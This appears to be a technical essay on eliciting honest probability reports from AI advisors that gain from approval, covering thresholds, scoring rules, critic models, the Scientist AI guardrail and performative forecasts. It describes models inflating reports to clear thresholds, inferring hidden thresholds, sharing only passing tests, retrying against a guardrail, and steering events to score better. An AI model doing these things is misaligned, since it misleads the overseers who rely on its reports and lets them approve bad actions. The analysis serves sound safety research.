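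The formula also has to change if the action's value to the advisor depends on the advisor's belief. It should then use the action's value to an advisor whose belief is at the principal's break-even point. With k/β = 0.1, the well-meaning advisor values a release at 0.02β when its belief is 0.8, so the threshold for this advisor should be 0.8 + √0.02, or about 0.941. But at the old threshold of 0.8, it made exactly the same reports as the advisor with a fixed stake. If the company inferred a fixed stake from those reports and set the threshold at 0.9, the well-meaning advisor would start inflating its reports at a belief of about 0.77.

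### When the stake is too large for any threshold

No report can exceed 1, so raising the threshold can offset the advisor's stake only up to a limit. Under the Brier score, that limit is γ/β = (1 − b)², which is 0.04 in the running example. If γ/β is 0.09, even a threshold of 1 lets through changes that the company should block, because the advisor will report 1 for any belief above 0.7.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that the company can still sort beliefs exactly if it approves only some of the proposals reported at 1. An approval probability of 0.04/0.09, or about 44%, reduces the expected value of claiming certainty to 0.04β, so only advisors with beliefs above 0.8 make the claim. But the company then randomly rejects more than half of the good changes and earns about 0.044 per proposal.

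This is the best rule among those that approve almost no change below break-even. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open whether it is the best rule overall, and in this example it isn't. The company does better by approving every report of 1. It then accepts some bad changes, for which the advisor's belief is between 0.7 and 0.8, but it earns 0.075 per proposal.

Neither the log score nor the charge has this limit. The log score's penalty for falsely claiming certainty is unlimited, and the company can set the charge to match a stake of any size.

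### Gradual rules that are steep enough

A sharp threshold may be impractical, for instance if the principal wants the chance of approval to rise continuously with the report. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a gradual rule can sort beliefs just as well. Their basic example is a curved ramp, which approves nothing up to b, everything from t* upwards, and reports in between with probability

q(r) = (β/γ)(r − b)².

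On the ramp, an advisor with belief p receives, apart from terms it can't affect,

β(r − 0.8)² − β(r − p)² = β(p − 0.8)(2r − 0.8 − p).

If p is above 0.8, this rises with r, so the advisor raises its report to 0.9, which guarantees approval. If p is below 0.8, this falls with r, so the advisor does best by reporting honestly and accepting a refusal. The outcome is the same as under the sharp threshold, including the inflated reports.

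More generally, a rule that never falls as the report rises sorts every belief correctly if and only if it stays at or below this ramp and reaches 1 at t*. A straight line can do this if its slope is at least 2/√(γ/β), which is 20 in the running example. A line with that slope rises from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at 0.9. The S-shaped rule from the previous section, whose steepest slope is 5, fails because it approves 12% of proposals reported at 0.7, where the ramp approves none.

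A rule that is slightly too shallow does little harm. The company's loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, because the advisors who stop short of full approval have beliefs just above 0.8, and their changes are worth little to the company. If the slope can't exceed 18, the company loses at most about 0.00002 per proposal under the best available rule.

Lovén and Tarkoma also prove that the rule needs a corner at t*. A smooth rule would have to flatten out just before it reached 1, so the last small gain in approval would not be worth the loss in accuracy. In practice this hardly matters, because the company loses almost nothing if the corner is slightly rounded.

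### Misjudging the stake

Both repairs depend on an estimate of γ, but one is more sensitive to errors in it than the other. Suppose the company estimates the stake at 0.009β when it is really 0.01β.

The charge then leaves the advisor with a net gain of 0.001β from each release, a tenth of the original stake. The advisor still inflates its report whenever its belief is within the square root of 0.001 of the threshold. Inflation starts at a belief of about 0.768, so the interval is still almost a third of its original width.

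With the other repair, the company sets the threshold at 0.8 + √0.009, or about 0.895, instead of 0.9. The advisor is still willing to exaggerate by up to 0.1, so changes go through whenever its belief is at least about 0.795. A 10% error in the stake changes its square root by only about 5%.

The table gives the lowest belief at which a change goes live, and the company's loss per proposal, for several errors in the estimate.

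| Error in the estimated stake | Cutoff with the charge | Loss | Cutoff with the raised threshold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 0.729 | 0.0125 | 0.771 | 0.0021 |
| 10% too low | 0.768 | 0.0025 | 0.795 | 0.0001 |
| 10% too high | 0.832 | 0.0025 | 0.805 | 0.0001 |
| 50% too high | 0.871 | 0.0125 | 0.822 | 0.0013 |

If the company charges too much, the advisor has a net interest in preventing releases, so it reports just under 0.8 for some good changes. The loss with the charge is proportional to the error, whereas with the raised threshold it is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

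The charge doesn't require the company to know β, and it keeps more reports honest than the raised threshold does. When the estimate is 10% too low, about 3% of reports are false with the charge and 10% with the raised threshold.

Boutilier analyses a principal who knows each of the expert's possible gains only to within a range of width δ. The principal picks an estimate from each range and deducts it. The expert can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting, because the principal may have underestimated her gain from one decision by δ and overestimated it for another by δ. If the principal always takes the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ. Under the Brier score, her report will then be within √(δ/β) of her belief. If the company knows that a release is worth between 0.008β and 0.012β to the advisor, √(δ/β) is about 0.063.

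These bounds depend on how sharply the score penalises false reports near the threshold. A misreport elsewhere doesn't change the decision, so Boutilier suggests a score whose convex function curves most near the threshold and less where little is at stake.

### Advisors whose stakes are private

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes use the same idea to design a payment for principals who don't know their advisors' stakes. Their main example is a city that asks several experts how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some have ties to construction companies, while others own property that would lose value.

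The payment penalizes misreports most where the decision responds most to the reports. Suppose a single advisor's report affects the decision only between 0.75 and 0.85, where the chance of action rises evenly from 0 to 1. A small misreport within that range would then incur eleven times the penalty of an equally small one outside it.

Even so, Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment with a finite budget can rule out manipulation unless the decision ignores the reports. When the city's spending rises in proportion to the average report, the worst-case error grows with the total stake divided by the budget, and with the square of the slope of that rule. A steeper rule gives the experts more reason to exaggerate and turns any given exaggeration into a larger change in spending.

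Adding experts reduces the error if their total stake stays the same. But if every new expert has an equal stake in the same direction, as copies of one model might, the total stake grows in proportion to the number of experts, and adding them no longer reduces the error.

The result is worse when the intended decision jumps. If it jumps by an amount d, then for any budget and any positive stake, the actual decision is off by at least d/16 in some cases. This doesn't contradict the exact results for the charge and the raised threshold, because Wüthrich and colleagues require every payment to be a strictly proper score, which excludes a charge for the action, and their principal has to choose one rule without knowing the advisors' stakes.

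They find an exact remedy when the stakes come from bribes. In their model, a construction company promises an expert a sum for each unit the city spends, so the company also pays for spending that would have happened without the bribe. If the city's budget for rewarding accuracy is large enough, a bribe changes the decision too little to cover this cost, and the company doesn't offer one.

### Who else reads the report

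If only the approval rule uses the report, the inflated reports under a raised threshold do no harm. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of an AI agent that asks permission to act without human review. In this case, the charge would make the reports honest but would not improve the decisions.

The inflation matters when someone else uses the number. The second company from the earlier example, with a break-even probability of 0.75, is safe because reports below 0.8 are now honest and every change reported at 0.9 has at least a 0.8 chance of working. But a more cautious company that gains 1 from a working change and loses 9 from a broken one breaks even at 0.9. If it treats reports of 0.9 as accurate, it accepts changes that work only 85% of the time and loses an average of 0.5 on each. Raising the threshold therefore moves the losses caused by pooling from less cautious readers to more cautious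 ones.

Lovén and Tarkoma list three ways in which others may depend on the number:

- A person may act on it directly, as when a clinician reads a triage score.
- Someone may average several reports. If ten advisors all believe 0.85 and report 0.9, the average is still 0.9.
- Someone may use it to set a price. An insurer covering the loss of 4 from a broken release would expect to pay out 0.4 on a change reported at 0.9, when the true average is 0.6.

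A reader who knows the scheme can treat 0.9 as "between 0.8 and 0.9", but still can't tell the pooled changes apart. The company may have the same problem if it later becomes more cautious and wants to review past releases, because it won't be able to tell from the reports which pooled changes were close to 0.8. When these uses of the reports matter, the charge is the better repair, provided the company can impose it.

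### Whether a charge can reach a model

A principal can charge a human expert money, but can penalize a model only through the reward that shapes its behaviour. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that if someone else's training has already fixed that reward, the principal has no way to impose the penalty. Announcing a penalty to a finished model changes its reports only if training has taught it to respond to such penalties.

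A developer who controls the training has more options. If training gives the model a bonus of γ for approval, deducting γ just means removing the bonus. An indirect gain, such as a reward for finished tasks, is harder to handle. The compensation rule would deduct that reward whenever the model received it. If the same model writes the code and reports the probability, the deduction would also remove its incentive to write good code, unless the developer could apply the deduction only when training the model to report.

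Raising the threshold requires no payment, but it works only if the advisor adapts. Suppose a model learned its habits under a threshold of 0.8 and keeps them after the company switches to 0.9. It reports 0.8 when its belief is between 0.7 and 0.8, and it reports beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 honestly. The new rule blocks both groups, so the company avoids the bad changes in the first group but loses the good ones in the second. Its loss is still 0.025 per proposal. To get the benefit, the developer would have to train the model under the new threshold or train it to respond to whatever threshold it is given.

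Randomness in the model's reports causes a related problem. If the reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier training example, the chance of approval rises with a slope of at most about 4, but exact sorting requires a slope of 20. With the threshold at 0.9, a model with a belief of 0.85 would raise the centre of its reports only to about 0.869 and would win approval about 38% of the time.

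### Attitudes to risk, repeated decisions and mixed advisors

Both repairs also assume that the advisor cares only about its average payoff. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how risk aversion undermines a Brier-type payment even when the advisor has no stake in the decision. In their example, an analyst believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success and earns 100[1 − (r − y)²], where r is the reported probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest report pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 in either case, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer.

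If the principal knows the analyst's attitude to risk, it can adjust the payment to make honesty optimal again, and then deduct the stake as before. If it doesn't, it needs a payment that works at every degree of risk aversion. Liu and Saona show that, for a standard form of risk aversion, such a payment can reveal little more than which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely, so it would not help a company whose threshold is 0.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains models to maximise average reward, so risk aversion may be less of a problem for models than for people.

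Lovén and Tarkoma model an advisor that makes a single report. They suggest that over many decisions, a threat to withdraw the advisor's autonomy after repeated overstatement could lower the value of approval, but they leave the analysis open. Such a threat would work slowly, because detecting an overstatement of 0.05 takes hundreds of outcomes. Repetition could also give the advisor another reason to distort its reports, if it knows the company will use them to set future thresholds.

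Compensation costs more when the principal consults several experts in turn. In a market scoring rule, each expert can revise the current forecast if she pays her predecessor's score and receives her own, so the principal in effect pays only the last expert. In the working paper behind his article, Boutilier considers experts who also care about the decision. Such an expert may prefer to keep quiet if the current forecast already leads to a decision she likes. To keep every expert willing to take part, the principal seems to need a subsidy that grows with the number of experts, even if they all want the same decision.

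Finally, the company may be unable to tell apart advisors with different stakes. Suppose half of the proposals come from advisors with γ/β = 0.01 and half from advisors with no stake. A threshold of 0.8 lets the first group push through bad changes, while a threshold of 0.9 blocks good changes from the second. Either way, the company loses 0.0125 per proposal on average. The best single threshold is 0.85, which halves the loss to 0.00625. No charge between zero and γ reduces the loss below 0.0125, because any saving on the first group is offset by an equal loss on the second.

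## Repairs when the stake is unknown

A charge or a raised threshold works well only if the company has a fair estimate of the advisor's stake, and often it doesn't. The model's bias towards action may come from rewards that another developer chose, and may be stronger for some kinds of proposal than for others. The company can still keep the threshold secret, so that the advisor can't calculate how far to move its report. It can also get the report from a different model that has no stake in the decision.

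### Hiding the threshold

Shading pays under a known threshold because the advisor can move its report exactly to t and stop there. An advisor that doesn't know t has to guess. Let F(r) be the probability it gives to the threshold being at or below r, and let f be the density of that guess. A report of r is then worth

−β(r − p)² + γF(r).

To the advisor, the sharp threshold now looks like a gradual approval rule, so the formula for gradual rules applies with f in place of the slope. The report shifts by about γf(p)/(2β).

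If the advisor thinks every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, f is 1 everywhere and the shift is γ/(2β). In the running example, γ/β is 0.01, so the shift is 0.005, compared with up to 0.1 when the advisor knows that t is 0.8. The company still applies a threshold of 0.8, so it releases changes that the advisor believes have at least a 0.795 chance of working. It loses about 0.00006 per proposal instead of 0.025.

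Hiding the threshold also helps when the stake is larger than the company suspects. At γ/β = 0.04, the company loses everything it would earn if the threshold is known, but if it is hidden, the shift is 0.02 and the loss is only 0.001. This protection fails when the stake is large enough. At γ/β = 0.64, the shift is 0.32, and the company releases changes with a 0.48 chance of working, so it would do better to reject them all.

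Other readers benefit too, because different beliefs still lead to different reports. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that when the Brier score produces the same shift for every belief, one published correction makes the reports accurate for everyone. The company would need to know the stake to calculate that correction, but an error of 0.005 seldom matters.

### A secret threshold is not a random one

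The company could instead draw a new threshold between 0 and 1 for every proposal. The advisor would face the same uncertainty and would again add 0.005 to its reports, but the decisions would be far worse. A change reported at 0.5 would go live half the time, at an average loss of 1.5. A change reported at 0.9 would fail to go live one time in ten.

Under this rule, the probability of approval equals the report. Even if every report were honest, the company would earn the average of p(5p − 4) over all beliefs, which is 5/3 − 2, or about −0.33 per proposal. The small shift in the reports lowers this to −0.34. The company would earn 0 by never acting, and it earns 0.075 with the known threshold despite the shading. Lovén and Tarkoma prove more generally that an approval probability rising in a straight line over the whole range can't sort good proposals from bad ones. Neighbouring beliefs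 get almost the same chance of approval, while the principal wants to reject every proposal below b and approve every one above it.

Drawing the threshold from a narrow range does much less damage. If the company draws each threshold from between 0.75 and 0.85, it loses about 0.007 per proposal when γ/β is 0.01, and 0.002 when the advisor has no stake. With a known threshold of 0.8, the corresponding losses are 0.025 and 0. The narrow draw's one advantage over a fixed secret threshold is that the company can announce the range, because the advisor can't learn a number that the company hasn't drawn yet.

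### How the secret gets out

The advisor learns something about a fixed threshold from every decision. If the company releases a change reported at 0.83 and blocks one reported at 0.76, the threshold lies between them. With reports spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap between the highest blocked report and the lowest approved one shrinks to about 0.1 after 20 decisions and 0.02 after 100. The table shows how this affects the company when the threshold is 0.8, in the middle of the gap.

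| Where the advisor thinks the threshold is | Decisions seen | Lowest belief released | Loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | none | 0.795 | 0.00006 |
| Between 0.75 and 0.85 | about 20 | 0.750 | 0.006 |
| Between 0.79 and 0.81 | about 100 | 0.710 | 0.020 |
| Exactly 0.8 | – | 0.700 | 0.025 |

An advisor could find the threshold faster by choosing each report to halve the range in which the threshold could lie. It would then need seven decisions to place the threshold within 0.01.

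A model that starts afresh with each proposal may never see those decisions, but it can learn the threshold in other ways. A design document or a line in a code repository may state it. The model can also work it out if it knows the company's values. For example, if a broken change costs four times what a working one earns, the model can calculate that the threshold is 0.8. Some principals can't keep the threshold secret. A hospital that offers biopsies above a 20% risk will usually have to tell its patients that figure.

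Training is the most serious leak, because it can push reports above the threshold even when the model has no information about where the threshold is. In a selection experiment by Lovén and colleagues, a language model produced a pool of answers, each with a confidence report. The researchers then selected answers by accuracy plus a bonus for reports that cleared a threshold. They used the same pool for thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the model could not have tailored its reports to any of them. With the threshold at 0.7, on tasks where the model's real success rate was lower than that, 66% of the selected reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the researchers selected answers at random. Reinforcement learning on the same payoff would push reports the same way.

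A developer who can't remove the bonus can vary the threshold during training. If each episode draws a new threshold at random between 0 and 1, the bonus averages γr, which raises every report by the same 0.005. Bad approvals do no harm in training, provided no real code goes live. The company can then apply a fixed threshold in use, which keeps the shift small and avoids the bad decisions a random threshold would cause.

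### Taking the report from another model

Separating the roles of acting and reporting helps more, if its conditions hold. Lovén and colleagues analyse a pair of models in which one always proposes the most valuable action and the other, the critic, states the probability that the action will succeed. The critic is rewarded only by its Brier score, so it gains nothing from approval and does best by reporting its belief. A sharp threshold then approves exactly the proposals whose chance of success is at least t.

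In the running example, the company would set t at 0.8 and earn the full 0.1 per proposal, even if it announced t. It wouldn't need to know the acting model's stake in approval. But nobody would carry out the blocked proposals unless the company passed them to a person or a more capable system.

Having a separate model make the forecasts also removes the acting model's incentive to propose a small patch instead of a large rewrite just because the patch is easier to forecast, since the acting model is not scored on forecast accuracy. It may still choose the patch if its training rewards approval, because an honest report would block the rewrite.

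The result depends on two conditions. The first is that the reporter knows what the acting model knows. In the earlier example of 100 code changes, if only the acting model can tell the better half from the worse, an honest reporter answers 0.8 every time. The company then gains nothing, just as if the reporter had pooled its reports on purpose.

Giving the reporter more information is hard when the information comes from the acting model. An acting model with an incentive to get approval can run ten tests and share only the eight that passed. The reporter would then make an honest estimate from selected evidence. It is safer for the reporter to read the code and run the tests itself.

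The reporter must also have no stake of its own. If it is a copy of the acting model, it might share that model's bias towards getting tasks finished. Developers might also give it a stake unintentionally, by replacing reporters that block many proposals with ones that block fewer. This selection would reward approval even if each reporter were scored only on accuracy.

Even a reporter with no stake needs training that rewards true probabilities. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past a protected object. The arm pushed only if the predicted probability of a hazard was at most 0.23. The model's hazard estimates were initially off by about 2 percentage points. The researchers then continued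 its training with truthful comparisons, in which a judge chose which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened.

This common form of feedback moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation it was predicting. An outcome can win a comparison by resembling the truth, even if it never happens. Under the old threshold, the share of pushes wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13%. On a scale where a success is worth 100 points, the arm earned about 3 points less per decision than it did with a model that learned from the same comparisons under a better objective. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss, but required the true frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Most of the loss came from four physically impossible outcomes, and it averaged less than 1 point when the researchers excluded them.

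### Mistakes near the threshold

A reporter with no stake will still make mistakes, and the average accuracy score is a poor guide to how much they matter. Suppose one reporter overstates beliefs between 0.75 and 0.8 by 0.05, another overstates beliefs between 0.1 and 0.3 by 0.2, and both are otherwise accurate. The second reporter's errors add 64 times as much to the average Brier charge but never change a decision. The first reporter's errors release 5% of all proposals wrongly and cost the company 0.006 per proposal. Shi and colleagues likewise note that an error changes their robot's action if it crosses the threshold, while a larger error that stays on the same side may not.

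Lovén and colleagues show that when a reporter's errors are random with typical size σ, the share of wrong approvals grows in proportion to σ, but the accuracy penalty grows with σ². For example, a reporter that is too high or too low by 0.05, with equal probability, has an average Brier penalty of only 0.0025 but misjudges 5% of all proposals. Halving the error cuts the penalty to a quarter, but the reporter still misjudges 2.5% of proposals.

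As with shading, the company's loss falls to a quarter, so the slower improvement matters mainly when each wrong approval is serious in itself or when the threshold is far from the principal's real break-even point.

An acting model with a stake can turn an honest reporter's random errors into systematic ones by resubmitting a change. Suppose the reporter's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. A change with a 0.7 chance of working then passes a threshold of 0.8 about 2% of the time. If the acting model can submit ten versions with the same chance of working, and the errors are independent, at least one passes about 21% of the time.

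Some systems are built to allow such retries. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a separate guardrail model that checks each proposed action before it happens. If the guardrail blocks an action, it gives the reason in a sentence or two, and the agent proposes another action from the same position. The explanation can steer the agent towards a safer action, but it can also show an agent that is optimizing only for approval what to change. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring a higher report on each one, would reduce this problem.

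### Where to keep the threshold

Where the developer puts the threshold affects how much the reporting model can learn about it and whether training rewards the model for crossing it.

| Where the threshold is | What the model can learn about it | Whether training rewards crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The exact value | Only if training with such prompts also rewards approval |
| Learned in fine-tuning | A habit of reporting or acting around one value | Usually, since rewards on either side of the value are what teach it |
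| In outside code | Nothing directly, but past decisions and feedback can reveal it | Only if the code also decides which training episodes earn a reward |
| In outside code, with varied thresholds in training | The range used in training | Yes, but about equally everywhere, so the shift stays small |

Whether a model misreports depends more on what it is rewarded for than on whether it knows the threshold. A model trained only on accuracy gains nothing from reading in its prompt that the threshold is 0.8. But a model rewarded for approval can drift towards 0.8 without seeing the number. If the model also knows the threshold and gains from crossing it, it can report exactly the probability needed, and adjust its report when the company moves the threshold.

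A fine-tuned threshold is the hardest to change, because the company has to retrain the model whenever its own costs change. A threshold in the prompt is easy to change, but He and colleagues found that a model that also has to apply the threshold may do so only partly.

Code outside the model applies the threshold exactly, and an auditor can read that code. But the threshold may need to change when the model is retrained. The robot's threshold of 0.23 was sensible for the original predictor but bad after further training, when the best value was between 0.42 and 0.46. A company that updates its reporter should check the threshold against new outcomes, even if its own costs haven't changed.

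Hybrids can also divide the work among an acting model, a reporter and code. The prompt might tell the acting model that mistakes would be serious, so that it proposes suitable changes. The reporter sees only the proposal, and the code stores the threshold. This hides the threshold from the reporter, but an acting model that sees the decisions may still infer it.

### Predictors designed to have no stake

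The best-known attempt to build a reporter without a stake is the Scientist AI, a proposal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes using it as a guardrail. A predictor estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and the system rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A low report lets the action through, so a predictor that favoured action would understate the probability of harm. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, describes a form of role separation in which a neutral estimator holds a generator accountable.

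Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose keeping the estimator neutral by giving it "no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about", which amounts to setting γ to zero. Under their method, consequence-invariant training, the predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may not reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, or choose between versions of it by comparing their errors in use. They can add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

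The data also need preparation so that the model can learn from what people write without copying their aims. A sentence from a web page is recorded as something a particular author wrote, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.

The threshold stays in code outside the predictor. This code compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if the system withholds it, and blocks the answer if the difference exceeds the threshold. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that small risks count. A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin because the predictor's estimates are approximate.

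If the software company's reporter is always 0.05 too high or too low, adding a margin by raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 stops every bad release. But it also blocks enough good changes to double the company's loss, from about 0.006 to 0.0125 per proposal. The margin makes sense when a bad release is much worse than the break-even calculation assumes.

The main safety argument bounds the probability that this training still produces a dangerous predictor. Among all predictors with about the same training loss, let R be the largest share that would be dangerous before training begins, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability is then at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of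 them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences.

The bound follows easily if C and R are small, so the dispute is about whether they are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be calculated in practice and that errors need not be independent. A single hidden tendency to understate one kind of harm could cause thousands of errors. They reply that such a tendency would be rare among predictors with the same loss and that nothing in training would favour it. Finding many dangerous predictors with the same loss in experiments would refute this claim, but failing to find them would not prove it.

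The argument also gives little help with a single decision near a threshold. A single overestimate of 0.04 is enough to release a code change with a 0.76 chance of working, and it requires no coordination. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power from their guarantee. The training method is the part of the proposal that is useful to the software company, because it would remove the reason for errors to lean towards approval.

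Bengio and colleagues say that the formal version of this method's requirement is difficult to test from a predictor's behaviour, so a buyer would have to inspect how the developer trained and selected the predictor. They also leave open how to find out what a model knows but can't put into words. Their paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm or report a trained predictor.

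An earlier experiment shows that a guardrail needs both accurate harm estimates and a suitable threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested several guardrails at different rejection thresholds over 10,000 simulated episodes. A guardrail with access to the true harm probabilities kept deaths near zero at strict thresholds but not at a threshold of 10%, because risks that are acceptable one at a time add up. An agent that takes a 5% risk forty times has an 87% chance of at least one disaster. Another guardrail overestimated harm and rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With looser settings, a third guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions that were dangerous half the time.

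Bengio and colleagues distinguish the limit on each decision from a limit on the total risk, and say that a real system must connect the two. Their rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. For a patient who may have cancer, refusing a biopsy is also risky, so the threshold needs a separate analysis.

A predictor without a stake doesn't make the whole system neutral, because the agent whose actions it checks may still seek approval and search for proposals that the predictor misjudges. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that in the short term such predictors could improve the monitors that companies already use on untrusted agents. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other checks that are partly independent of the predictor. For a software patch, the paper's example, these could include tests that neither model wrote. An agent that had found a weakness in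 the predictor would still have to pass them.

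## Reports that change the event they predict

The repairs so far all assume that the decision does not affect the event's probability, but often the decision is meant to change it. For example, a school may give extra attention to students with a low predicted chance of graduating, in the hope that they will graduate. In such cases, even an advisor whose only goal is a high accuracy score can gain from a false report.

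A performative prediction is one whose publication or use changes the probability of the predicted event. Let f(r) be the event's probability after the advisor reports r. A report is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning it is still correct after its own effect. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty.

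If the report affects the event only through a threshold rule, f has just two values. The event has probability p₀ when the report is below t and the principal does nothing, and p₁ when the report reaches t and the principal acts. Changing the report therefore changes the probability only if the report crosses t.

### An event with no honest forecast

Suppose the software company releases a change to its users in stages, and halts the rollout if the advisor reports at least a 0.3 chance of an outage. The chance is 0.6 if the rollout continues and 0.05 if the company halts it. No report can match the chance that results from it, because any report below 0.3 lets the rollout continue, which makes the chance 0.6, and any report of 0.3 or more halts it, which makes the chance 0.05.

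The advisor still has a best report under the Brier score.

| Report | Company's decision | Chance of an outage | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | continues | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Just under 0.3 | continues | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | halts | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | halts | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The advisor reports 0.3, six times the actual chance of an outage, but halting may still be the right decision. If an outage is four times as bad as a halt, the expected harm is equal to 2.4 halts for continuing and 1.2 for halting, which includes the remaining risk of an outage.

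The advisor will, however, look far too cautious in the company's records, because only about 5 in 100 of the rollouts for which it reported a 0.3 probability of an outage have one. If the company retrains the advisor to match those records, the advisor will report 0.05 and the rollouts will continue, with outages in 60 out of 100. Retraining on the new records raises the report to 0.6, which halts the rollouts and brings the outage rate back to 5%. If the company keeps retraining this way, the reports will keep alternating between 0.05 and 0.6.

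Random reports can restore calibration in a weak sense. Suppose the advisor reports 0.3 in six cases out of eleven and slightly less in the other five. Outages then occur in 30% of cases overall, so the reports look calibrated when rounded. But the company's decisions are now random, and the expected Brier loss is 0.21 instead of 0.11.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass calibration tests of this kind, no matter how abruptly reports change the event. Such forecasts can still be poor. In one example, the calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier loss of about 0.25, the worst possible, although always reporting 0 or always reporting 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

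### An event with two honest forecasts

Suppose a large investor withdraws its deposits from a bank if the advisor reports at least a 0.5 chance that the bank will fail. The bank fails with probability 0.2 if the deposits stay and 0.9 if the investor withdraws them. Reports of 0.2 and 0.9 are both fixed points.

An honest report of r has an expected Brier loss of r(1 − r), which is 0.16 for the lower report and 0.09 for the higher one. The advisor therefore reports 0.9, the investor withdraws, and the bank probably fails. The advisor has helped cause the failures it predicts, but an audit of its record would find nothing wrong, because every report is honest and nine in ten of the banks it rates at 0.9 fail, as calibration requires.

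Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example, in which a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a bank run and readers respond gradually. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points, meaning that each would be accurate if published. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score and 0.6 has a worse one, but depositors would prefer 0.1 to 0.9 because it makes a run less likely.

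### Why accuracy favours predictable events

With f(r) in place of a fixed p, the expected Brier loss is

(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)),

and the report can now alter both terms, not just the first. The second is largest when the event's probability is one half and vanishes when the outcome is certain. An advisor can therefore improve its score by making the event easier to predict, whether or not that is good for the principal.

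The reduction in the second term gives the advisor something like a stake in the decision. In the bank example, triggering the withdrawal is worth 0.07 Brier points to the advisor. In the rollout example, a halt is worth 0.24 − 0.0475, or about 0.19, and the advisor loses 0.0625 of that by reporting falsely.

This implicit stake can lead the advisor to misreport even when exactly one honest report exists. Suppose the chance of an outage is 0.2 if the rollout continues and again 0.05 if the company halts it. The company should continue, at an average cost of 0.8 rather than 1.2, and a report of 0.2 would be correct. But that report has an expected loss of 0.16, while a report of 0.3, which halts the rollout, has an expected loss of only 0.11. The advisor therefore reports 0.3. It does the same whenever the chance of an outage without a halt is between about 0.126 and 0.3, so the company in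 effect applies a threshold less than half as high as the one it chose.

A larger accuracy weight does not help because it multiplies both terms of the loss. The company could penalize the advisor for the gain in predictability, but the right penalty depends on p₀ and p₁, which the company is trying to find out.

In ordinary forecasting, a bonus that depends only on the outcome is harmless, because no report can change the advisor's chance of receiving it. Here the report can change that chance, so the bonus can affect what the advisor reports. If the investor gives the advisor more than 0.1 points whenever the bank survives, the advisor prefers to report 0.2. The reward then reflects the investor's own values, and too large a bonus would give the advisor an incentive to hide real danger.

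Training only on past records removes the direct reward for steering, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could still arise. A model may search through possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Competition may favour the models whose live forecasts score best. A model trained on history may also generalise to maximising its score once it knows it can influence events.

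### When the influence is gradual

Long before AI, economists debated whether honest public forecasts can exist. According to Perdomo, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a correct forecast can exist despite these reactions. Their proofs require f to be continuous, so they do not cover a threshold.

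Even when an honest report exists, a proper score may not favour it. Let G(r) be the expected score of an honest report of r. For the Brier score, this is now r² − r. The simpler r² used earlier differs from it by a payment that depends on the outcome, which no longer leaves the advisor's choice unaffected. By the tangent construction, an advisor that reports r expects

G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r),

and the derivative of this with respect to r is

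G″(r)(f(r) − r) + G′(r)f′(r).

At a fixed point the first term is zero, so an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be best only if G′(r) or f′(r) is also zero. Under the Brier score, this happens only if the report is exactly one half or if small changes in the report have no effect on the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point.

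For example, suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and reporting any other number moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the number reported. The only honest report is 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21. The advisor does better by reporting 0.8, which raises the chance to 0.725 and lowers the expected loss to 0.205.

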